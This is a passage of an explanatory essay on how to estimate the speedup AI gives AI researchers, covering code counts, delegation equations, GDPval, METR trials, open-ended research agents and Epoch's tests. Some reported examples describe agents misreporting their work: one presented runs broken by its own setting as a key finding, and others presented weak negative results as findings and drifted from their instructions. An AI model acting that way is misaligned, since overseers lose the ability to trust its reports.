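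Kwa doubts that wordier code accounts for much more than a factor of two in the increase in output. Kwa argues that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the later rise to 8 times must have another cause. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence about newer models is anecdotal. Kwa also concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

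Some of the code may do something new that hardly matters. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have used AI to generate a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Nobody would have done either by hand, but the work still has some value. If a job would take 25 hours by hand and a sensible person thinks it worth spending one hour on with AI, then each of those 25 hours is worth at least 1/25 of an hour of ordinary coding.

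Low-value jobs like these also bias measurements of time saved, and even a useful job can be hard to value. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but they were worth less than four years of research, because Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

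People also may not spend their time where it is most useful, because coding with agents can be fun and company policy may encourage it. The CES calculation infers the value of code from how much people choose to produce, so if they produce it for reasons other than its usefulness, the calculation overestimates the uplift.

Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft of Kwa's note, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Multiplying these corrections reduces eight to 8 / (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7, which Rush puts closer to 2.5. The square root of either is about 1.6. Rush agrees that an uplift above two is plausible, but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single metric, and is more worried about which people the figure covers.

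Kwa replies, in effect, that an uplift below two requires large corrections and little help from AI with anything except code. If AI makes non-coding work even 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 rises to 3.22. But the same assumption raises Rush's figure only to about 1.9, and Rush's correction for wordiness is smaller than the central estimate from METR's experiment. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5. The code count seems compatible with an uplift anywhere from about 1.6 to 3, and Anthropic could narrow that range by measuring how wordy its code is and how its researchers divide their time.

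### From faster researchers to faster progress

To turn researcher uplift into research acceleration, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which is Cobb-Douglas again with labour and computing power as the inputs:

$$\text{research acceleration} = (\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{change in compute})^{0.45}$$

If compute is held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. Kwa's overall uplift estimate of 2.5 gives a factor of about 1.7, and Rush's figures give about 1.3. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this difference between uplift and research speed to reconcile a researcher uplift well above two with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall progress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's estimate by September was a speedup of at least 1.5.

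The exponents are also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates such exponents using a standard result from economics, that an input's exponent equals its share of spending if a company divides its budget well. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third instead of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 gives an acceleration of only 1.41.

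Kwa also notes that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, this multiplies total research input by about 1.6 a year regardless of how much AI helps, and any research acceleration from AI adds to that growth.

### Working back from doubled progress

In November, Cotra worked in the opposite direction, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and estimating how much faster the researchers must be working.

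Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of each unit of it. Anthropic sometimes calls these efficiency gains "compute multipliers". Effective compute is training compute times these multipliers, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, compute multipliers must grow three times as fast for total growth to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra puts the required factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

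Finding compute multipliers takes both labour and experiments. Cotra treats the two as about equally important, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. The labour uplift then has to be the square of the speedup in finding compute multipliers, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, the required uplift would be about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

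Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growing staff and compute made up for new ideas getting harder to find. A company that now progresses faster but hires at the old rate needs more and more help from AI to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the necessary uplift might be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

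Cotra points out that a tenfold uplift is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because people working side by side get in each other's way. Kwa uses "parallel uplift" for the equivalent of having more researchers. Researcher uplift describes the value of the work, not which work gets done. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that people who worked faster without AI would still write less code than people working at normal speed with AI, because writing it by hand would still take them more effort.

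### How firm is the factor of ten?

Each step in this calculation magnifies errors from the one before. To see how much, take the range of results from METR's assessment, attribute 80% of any acceleration to AI as METR does, and apply Cotra's method with half of past growth coming from compute multipliers:

| Pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone | Speedup in compute multipliers | Researcher uplift |
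|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (central) | 1.72 | 2.44 | 6.0 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 2.52 | 4.04 | 16 |

The pace varies less than threefold, but the uplift varies twelvefold. The lower estimates would be consistent with Kwa's figure or even Rush's.

The table leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which could matter more than anything in it. As a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling each year. If so, each time efficiency doubles, researchers need twice the effort to keep progress going at the same rate. On the table's central row, a company would get one doubling ahead of its old trend in about five months. It would then need twice the research effort to maintain its pace. With no extra chips and an exponent of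 0.5, that takes four times the labour, so an uplift of 6 would have to rise to 24.

That seems too high to believe, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. Perhaps AI caused less of the acceleration, or the difficulty of finding ideas is rising more slowly than those growth rates suggest. Cotra's step from 4–9 to about 10 looks like a rough judgement and could be far off in either direction.

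Kwa's figure of 2.5 is lower than Cotra's 10 partly because Kwa used code from the second quarter, while Cotra describes October, when Anthropic's staff had stronger models. Kwa also counts only the help with code, which explains another part of the gap. If half of the work was coding, a tenfold uplift from code alone would require a hundred times as much code. Even with 20 times as much code, the other work would have to go five times as fast. So Cotra's figure only makes sense if AI now helps a great deal with choosing experiments and interpreting results.

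"Progress" also means different things in the two estimates. If Kwa's acceleration of 1.77 means faster discovery of compute multipliers, and those supply half of all growth, models improve only 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.77 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. The code count therefore fits the lower end of METR's range better than its centre.

Staff reports only weakly support the higher figure of 10 from Cotra's calculation. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, but they may be thinking only of the tasks on which they use AI. If those tasks used to take half of their time and now go 12 times as fast, the researcher uplift is about 3.5 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.85 under the fixed mix.

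More formal surveys give lower numbers. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring was the median answer in a poll of 130 people on its research teams. The poll counted only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and tried to separate gains in speed from gains in the value of their work. Cunningham and colleagues put the self-reported gains from that survey at 1.4 to 2 times.

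### What AI contributes with and without people

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research effort comes from human researchers, AI researchers running on inference compute (the computing power used to run a trained model), and compute for experiments. A better AI model can make people more productive, and it can also make discoveries by itself. Cunningham and colleagues list these effects as separate quantities to measure. Researcher uplift is evidence about the first, and autonomous scores are evidence about the second. For example, a researcher who says AI makes them four times as productive may not be counting an improvement that an agent found overnight without human direction.

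For the pace of progress, both contributions add to the same total. The quantity that matters most in their model is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by one percent:

$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}$$

The elasticity here is how much research effort grows as AI capability grows, and it affects whether progress could keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues find that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which at historical returns takes about 15% more research effort. (One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.) If a model one point better adds more than 15% to research effort, it helps produce an even larger improvement next time, and the acceleration sustains itself.

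Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual return is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any uplift. If engineers had since gained the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Even a tenfold uplift would mean only about 15% per point, and research effort would rise by less than that because labour is only part of it.

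The return on the latest points could be much higher than the average over all 16, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably rising. Taken at face value, the increase from Kwa's 2.5 in the spring to Cotra's 10 in October would put the recent return far above 15%, but the two figures come from different methods, and much of the difference between them may be error.

Faster discoveries may also have less effect on the final model than they seem to. Suppose training consists of two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. Even if the improved process comes to need almost no compute, training still needs half as much as before, for the same reason that instant coding at most doubles a researcher's output. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", periods of fast progress that end when the part AI can't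 improve becomes the bottleneck. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast on that chip.

### What data are missing?

The least-known figure is how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this spending, although in their model it largely determines how strongly research effort responds to better AI. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that doesn't show whether the share is now 1% or 30%.

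Evidence on what AI contributes alone is also hard to use, because it comes mostly from benchmarks, whose questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real model. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how AI systems perform on real training problems, ideally with the return on each dollar spent on agents alone, people alone and the two together. To measure AI's effect through people, they want a randomised trial of what people gain from a more capable model. Existing studies mostly compare having AI with not having it, which doesn't show how much one extra point of capability helps.

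Nobody has a good estimate of how well labour can replace experiments, either. One attempt to infer it from wages and the price of compute was inconclusive. A company could settle the question by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, but that would be expensive. As a much cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

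## When does an agent's score overstate the help a researcher gets?

All of these conversions start from a task speedup, which somebody has to measure or guess. Autonomous scores are much easier to get, but using them instead usually overstates the help a researcher gets with work handed over whole. An agent with a 50% success rate on four-hour test tasks will usually take over less than half of such work, even when the researcher's tasks are also four hours long, because the people who build a test do a lot that the researcher would have to do personally.

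An agent's score can overstate the help a researcher gets because it leaves out the work of writing the request, checking the result, and getting the job done if the agent fails. A test comes with complete instructions and a program to mark the result, and nobody has to finish the tasks the agent fails.

### The human time in one handed-over task

Suppose a task takes a researcher *H* hours by hand. Writing the request takes *W* hours, reviewing the result takes *V* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the researcher does the job by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected human time is

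$$T = W + V + (1-p)H,$$

and the task speedup is *H*/*T*.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a task that takes a researcher four hours, and the researcher does the task themselves when it fails. If the request takes 15 minutes to write and the result takes 30 minutes to review, the researcher spends 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.75 hours on average, a speedup of 1.45. If the review takes two hours, the average is 4.25 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent, even though the agent's score is still 50%.

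| Agent's success rate | Speedup with 30 minutes of review | Speedup with 2 hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 2.29 | 1.23 |
| 90% | 3.48 | 1.51 |
| 100% | 5.33 | 1.78 |

Handing over the task saves time only if *p* is greater than (*W* + *V*)/*H*. This threshold is 19% with the short review and 56% with the long one. Review time also limits how much a better agent can help. Even an agent that never failed would not double the researcher's speed if the researcher still spent two hours checking each result. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that this is an instance of Amdahl's law.

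The equation describes pure delegation, in which the researcher gives the agent no help along the way. In the earlier example of the slow training script, the agent succeeded alone 30% of the time on a job that took eight hours by hand. With 20 minutes of instructions and an hour and a half of checking, pure delegation would give a speedup of only 1.08, but the researcher's ten-minute correction raised it to 4.

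The equation also leaves out time spent waiting for the agent, assuming that the researcher does something else meanwhile. It understates an agent's usefulness by treating a failed result as worthless, and overstates it by assuming that the review catches every failure.

### OpenAI's version of the calculation

OpenAI has published real figures for a very similar equation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested models on work from 44 occupations, using tasks that professionals had drawn from their own jobs. For a subset of 220 tasks, they estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the model once and redoing the work if the result wasn't good enough:

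$$\text{speedup} = \frac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H}$$

Here *M* is the time the model takes to run, *R* is the expert's review time, and *w* is the model's win rate, the share of its results that expert graders preferred to a human professional's. On average, the tasks took 404 minutes to do by hand and 109 minutes to review.

GPT-5 produced a result about 90 times as fast as a person, but its win rate was 39%, so the speedup is only 1.12 once the expert has reviewed the result and redone the failures. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39. GPT-4o produced a result 327 times as fast as a person but won only 12.5% of the time. Trying it once slows the expert to 0.87 times their unaided speed, and retrying until a result is good enough slows them to 0.46 times. Lijo contrasts these figures with OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, which described models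 as "roughly 100x faster" than experts.

The break-even rule explains most of the pattern. Reviewing takes a little over a quarter as long as doing the work, so trying a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%. The small model o4-mini had a win rate of 29% and gave a speedup of 1.02.

Newer models win more often, but better results alone can't remove the review time. Lijo calculates that with GPT-5's running time and an expert who reviews every result, the speedup could not exceed 3.6x. At a win rate of 90%, the formula gives a speedup of 2.6x, and reviewing takes up about 70% of the remaining time.

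OpenAI's formula leaves out the time spent writing the request. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes per task when the expert tries it once, so a request that took longer than that to write would cancel the gain. The GDPval requests probably took a while to write. Their writers averaged 14 years of experience, and each task went through at least three human reviews. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried prompts that were 42% as long on average and left out details such as where to find data in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled to work out the missing context. A researcher can therefore save time by writing a shorter request, but GPT-5 may fail more often.

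On the other hand, the formula counts a result as a failure if it loses to an expert's work, even if it is still usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 results that had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only the bad or catastrophic results needed redoing, the speedup would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. The formula also ignores the time someone would have spent reviewing a human's work, and Patwardhan and colleagues say such review would be common for tasks like these. So with the same win rate, GPT-5 could hardly help an expert or could double their speed, depending on how good the work has to be.

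### When the review misses a failure

People choose how carefully to check a model's work, and the less they check, the more time they appear to save. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. If a study measured only time, the second analyst would show a 15-fold speedup, even though that brief still has two wrong figures.

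Suppose that in the four-hour task, the 30-minute review catches nine failures out of ten, and each missed failure wastes 20 hours later. The researcher doesn't redo the task after a missed failure, so the measured time falls from 2.75 to 2.55 hours and the apparent speedup rises from 1.45 to 1.57. Including the wasted hours, the average time is 3.55 hours and the true speedup is 1.13. If a missed failure wastes 40 hours, handing over the task takes longer than doing it by hand. Losses that large seem possible in AI research, where a wrong result can lead a team to spend weeks on the wrong follow-up experiments.

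Lijo also works out how much checking is worthwhile. In his model, the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If a fraction *q* of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R},$$

where *c* is the cost of a missed error and *R* is now the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds. Below the error rate *q*†, checking isn't worth the time. With *κ* = 5 minutes, a repair cost of 10 minutes and a cost of ten hours for a missed error, *q*† is about 0.85%.

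Because of the logarithm, cutting a model's error rate from 10% to 1% saves the reviewer only about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. Further progress helps only once the error rate is low enough to stop checking altogether. In this example, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors in any of them to be 95% confident that the rate was below that threshold. The logarithm depends on the assumed formula for finding errors, and Lijo shows that it disappears under some alternatives. But in all versions, trusting the model too much never makes the reviewer slower and never reduces the number of errors that get through.

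Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each AI-written brief. When he told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When he gave it the true error rate, it let none through. The test used one model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people. But it suggests that handing the review to a second AI won't remove the problem if that AI misjudges how reliable the first one is.

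### When the researcher already knows the code

*H* in the equation is the time the task would take the researcher by hand, and researchers often maintain the code they work on. At the ratios METR found on its own code, a task that takes an outside contractor four hours might take a maintainer 48 minutes or less. If the maintainer spends 45 minutes writing the request and reviewing the result, and the agent succeeds half the time, the expected time is 69 minutes, compared with 48 by hand. Maintainers probably also write requests and check code faster than outsiders do, but even if that halved the time for each, the speedup would be only 1.03.

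The best-known evidence of AI slowing people down comes from maintainers of this kind. In the first half of 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They randomly chose the tasks on which each developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

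The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This makes it hard to put much weight on staff estimates of their own productivity, although today's larger speedups may be easier to notice.

The slowdown is much less certain than the headline suggests. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Lijo reanalysed the public data and got 19% or 24%, depending on how he averaged the tasks. He also found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. That range is so wide because each task was done only once, with or without AI, so nobody can compare the two times for any task. AI may have helped a little on most tasks and wasted a lot of time on a few.

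The trial shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, seemingly enough to help with everyday programming, and still fail to help people who knew their code well. The result doesn't show which part of the equation was responsible, and the equation may not fit very well, since people working in a code editor often use AI for assistance instead of handing over whole tasks. The result is also out of date for current models. METR's later trial pointed towards a speedup, though developers kept some of the most promising tasks out of it.

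### When the task is a research question

Some tasks have no scoring program because the hard part is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested two such tasks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about how language models take on personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it usually receives.

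Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for chips. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach, and graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. This setup comes close to purely delegating a whole research question to the agent.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The people running the study intervened only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

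But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes:

- The agents had poor judgement about what publishable research requires. They abandoned promising hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and then presented the negative results as findings.
- They responded uncreatively to problems with their research design. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
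- They didn't backtrack far enough. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never returned to the search for a new one, despite having more than a hundred hours left.
- They used their resources badly. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They drifted away from their instructions. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

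These failures don't seem specific to one model or its software. Most of them recurred when the researchers repeated the task about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent. That agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

A test that scores engineering would have rated these agents highly, and as a measure of engineering the rating would have been correct. But the equation uses the success rate on the whole question, which was zero out of two, and reviewing the work took a long time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers partly because grading each one properly takes an expert days. Someone without the authors' knowledge might also have believed the agent's negative result about tables, which one of the authors, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

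The study did not test how much the same agents could help a researcher who supervised them. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting. A researcher who checked in after five hours and told the agent to keep exploring might have benefited a lot. The study deliberately excluded this kind of guidance, so the rejections are evidence about how agents perform when they work alone, not about how much they can help a researcher.

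The graders may also have been biased, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. I doubt that either bias could lower a good paper's score to 1 out of 6, but two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

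Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development at AI companies depends on open-ended research like these questions, as opposed to improving a number that a program can measure. This may be the most important uncertainty, because if most of the work is the second kind, ordinary test scores are a better guide to uplift than the two rejections suggest.

### When the result is partly right

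Most work that an agent gets wrong still has some value, so a researcher would often repair it instead of starting again. If a repair takes *F* hours, the last term of the equation becomes (1 − *p*)*F*. The agent's success rate then matters less than how long its failures take to fix, which a score doesn't measure.

In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, along with roughly the information a new employee would have, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on designing experiments and interpreting the results.

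The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, and say they would have rejected or sent back every one of the models' results if a person had submitted it.

One of the mistakes shows why review can take so long. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would look plausible in the write-up, so a reader would have to check the individual runs to discover that the experiment was broken. Fixing the limit is easy, but someone still has to rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

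In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November on six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. So a model could have the highest score on the index and still not do Epoch's work as well as Epoch expects of its staff.

An agent that fails to meet the standard can still save a researcher a lot of time. Suppose an agent never produces an acceptable result on a four-hour task, but an hour of repairs is always enough. If making the request and reviewing the result take 45 minutes, the researcher spends 1.75 hours instead of four, a speedup of 2.3. If the repairs take three and a half hours, the researcher spends 4.25 hours and loses time. A score of 65% on Epoch's criteria could lead to either outcome, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others and the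 missing 35% may account for most of the work.

Epoch has removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score, so the 65% leaves out some of the work where AI already saves Epoch's staff time.

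## Which useful abilities do tests of agents working alone leave out?

An agent can also be more useful than its score suggests. A researcher may find something useful in an attempt that a program marks as a failure. For example, an agent that fails to make a training script faster might still have correctly measured where the script spends its time. Other failed attempts need only a sentence of advice to succeed, which nobody gives in a test of an agent working alone.

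The earlier equation can include that advice. Suppose the researcher responds to a failed result with a hint. This takes *C* hours, including another look at the result, and rescues a fraction *r* of the failures. The researcher does the remaining tasks by hand, so the expected human time is

$$T = W + V + (1-p)\left[C + (1-r)H\right].$$

If the same four-hour task takes 15 minutes to request and 30 to review, and the agent succeeds alone only 10% of the time, the speedup without hints is 0.92, so handing over the task wastes time. If a half-hour hint rescues three failures out of four, the speedup rises to 1.90. Raising the agent's solo success rate to 50% with the same hint would increase the speedup to 2.67, while keeping the rate at 10% with a hint that always worked would increase it to 3.33. In this example, the agent's ability to use advice affects the speedup more than its ability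 to succeed alone.

### How much does guidance add?

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from advice on method. The researchers wrote 60 research projects across 11 sciences and gave agents several versions of each, with the same goal, data and marking but different guidance. In one project, the agent must predict how a two-dimensional system develops over time. The fullest version supplies the governing equation and the steps for solving it, the next describes only the type of equation and suitable methods, and the third gives just the observations and the goal.

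| Agent | Full procedure | Method only | Goal and data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 configurations | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" setting | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "xhigh" setting | 62.75 | 42.96 | 40.86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.05 | 35.45 | 33.09 |

With the full procedure, Claude Opus 5 did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on its "ultra" setting, but when the agents had to choose the method it was 11 points behind. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on "xhigh" show the same pattern. A researcher who already knows the procedure and wants someone to carry it out might do equally well with either agent in each pair, although their autonomous scores are far apart. (Claude Opus 5 had only one run, whereas the others had three.)

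Naming the method, however, raised the average score by only about 2.5 points over no guidance. It also used the most tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), at 6.91 million per project, compared with 4.35 million for the full procedure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a method's name can commit an agent to a direction while leaving it to reconstruct all the details. So a hint as general as "try a different numerical method" may do little to fix a failed attempt. A researcher who has seen the attempt can give a more specific hint, but ASI-Bench doesn't test this because it provides all its guidance before the agent starts.

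ASI-Bench also doesn't count the time it takes to write the guidance. Someone who can write out every step has already done much of the thinking, and in new research there may be nobody who knows the steps. The 24-point difference is good evidence that agents can carry out work they can't plan, but it doesn't measure how much time a researcher would save.

### Tasks that agents had failed alone

In *Code with Me or for Me*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave twenty students programming and data-analysis problems from two agent benchmarks, all of which existing agents had failed to solve. Each student spent 40 minutes with each of two tools. GitHub Copilot suggests code and answers questions while the person runs everything. OpenHands, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can edit files and run programs by itself. All the students used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent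 before.

Participants got 25% of the tasks right with the copilot and 60% with the agent. When they succeeded, they also spent less of their own time with the agent, an average of 12.5 minutes compared with 25.1 with the copilot. Including the time the agent spent working, the total was 27.9 minutes, so participants saved time only if they had something else to do while they waited.

Participants usually pasted in the task description, looked at what the agent had done and told it what was still wrong. One reported that a new dark mode for a plotting library couldn't be reversed. A test of an agent alone leaves out this sort of correction. However, Chen and colleagues didn't run OpenHands by itself on the same tasks, so some of the 60% may come from a better agent or a lucky attempt rather than the participants' help. The sample was also small, and current agents are much stronger than those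 of spring 2025.

### What else a researcher wants from an agent

Hints work only if the agent takes correction. The Decoder describes scientists who pushed back when GPT-5 answered too quickly. In one case, this turned an imprecise geometric sketch into a valid counterexample. A test that graded only the first answer would have recorded a failure. Other agents have handled correction badly. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a person and an agent share a document or notebook, and both can act at any time. When the researchers put a language model in the person's place, some of the pairs ran out of steps before finishing, most often because the agent ignored its partner's messages.

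A good colleague also asks for missing information. Suppose a researcher wants a new model evaluated "on the usual test set", and the project folder contains two versions of it. Asking which one to use takes a minute and could prevent a wasted day. When an agent is tested alone, there is nobody to ask and usually nothing missing, so it gets no credit for noticing a gap. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tests this ability by deliberately leaving out requirements. It compares agents told to treat the instruction as complete with agents told to inspect the project, run experiments and ask a simulated user when necessary.

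An agent that admits uncertainty can save a researcher a lot of checking. Suppose two agents each produce ten experimental results, three of them wrong, and each result takes half an hour to check. The first agent presents all ten with equal confidence, so the researcher spends five hours checking them. The second marks four as doubtful, including the three wrong ones, and checking those takes two hours. The researcher can skip the other six only after learning that the agent's doubts are reliable. A test that counts only correct results would give both agents 70%.

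Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, point out that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers. They also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which making a model as accurate as possible on its own could worsen the joint performance of person and model, because people found it harder to predict how a more complex model would behave. If that also holds for today's agents, a higher-scoring agent could sometimes give researchers less uplift.

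Even correct work is more useful if the agent explains it so that it is quick to check. The Decoder reports that an agent rewrote the statistical software bayesm to run two to twenty times faster. At first, though, it made errors in two of the more advanced methods that were barely visible in the results. One error was an inverted control parameter, an important one, which would probably have been much easier to find with a note matching each parameter in the new code to the original. In Chen and colleagues' study, 55% of participants said they understood the copilot's output better than the agent's, even though they got more tasks right with the agent. Someone had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why.

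An agent can help someone understand unfamiliar code even if it can't fix that code. Someone who inherits a training program might want to know why the learning rate (the setting that controls how much each step changes the model) jumps whenever a run restarts. An agent that points to the right line could save them an afternoon. A coding benchmark usually checks only whether the repaired program works, so an agent that finds the cause but writes a faulty repair gets no credit. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said the agent let them understand and change a large plotting library at the same time, without knowing beforehand how the code was organised.

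Criticising a plan may save the most time, because it can prevent an experiment that isn't worth running. If a researcher plans to compare two training methods but has tuned the settings of only one, a model that detects this could save days of computing without writing any code. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues offered this kind of criticism. The agents made little use of it, but a researcher willing to redesign the study could have used it.

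### Do better scores make people faster?

If solo tests miss so many useful abilities, a model's score should be a poor guide to how well people do with it. Two older experiments checked this. They used models that are now obsolete, so their results describe only past systems, but few later studies compare several models both alone and with people on the same tasks.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, randomly assigned most of their 243 programmers to work with no AI or with one of several language models, and later added a group using GPT-4o. The models were not shown the task descriptions, so the programmers had to explain what they wanted. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% better on a coding benchmark than the smaller CodeLlama model, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster than the smaller model's users (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 38.7%). GPT-3.5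 scored 85% better than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster.

These intervals overlap, so the study doesn't show that the smaller improvement in score helped people more. But a much better score clearly didn't make people proportionally faster. Part of the reason may be that the AI lacked context about the task, which participants complained about with every model. One wanted it to ask clarifying questions instead of making assumptions.

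*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar pattern with 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When people answered the questions with the models' help, the difference shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried each question themselves. Llama's score alone therefore understated how useful it was to people relative to GPT-4o. People using Llama did better than the model alone on 44% of questions, compared with only 15% for people using GPT-4o.

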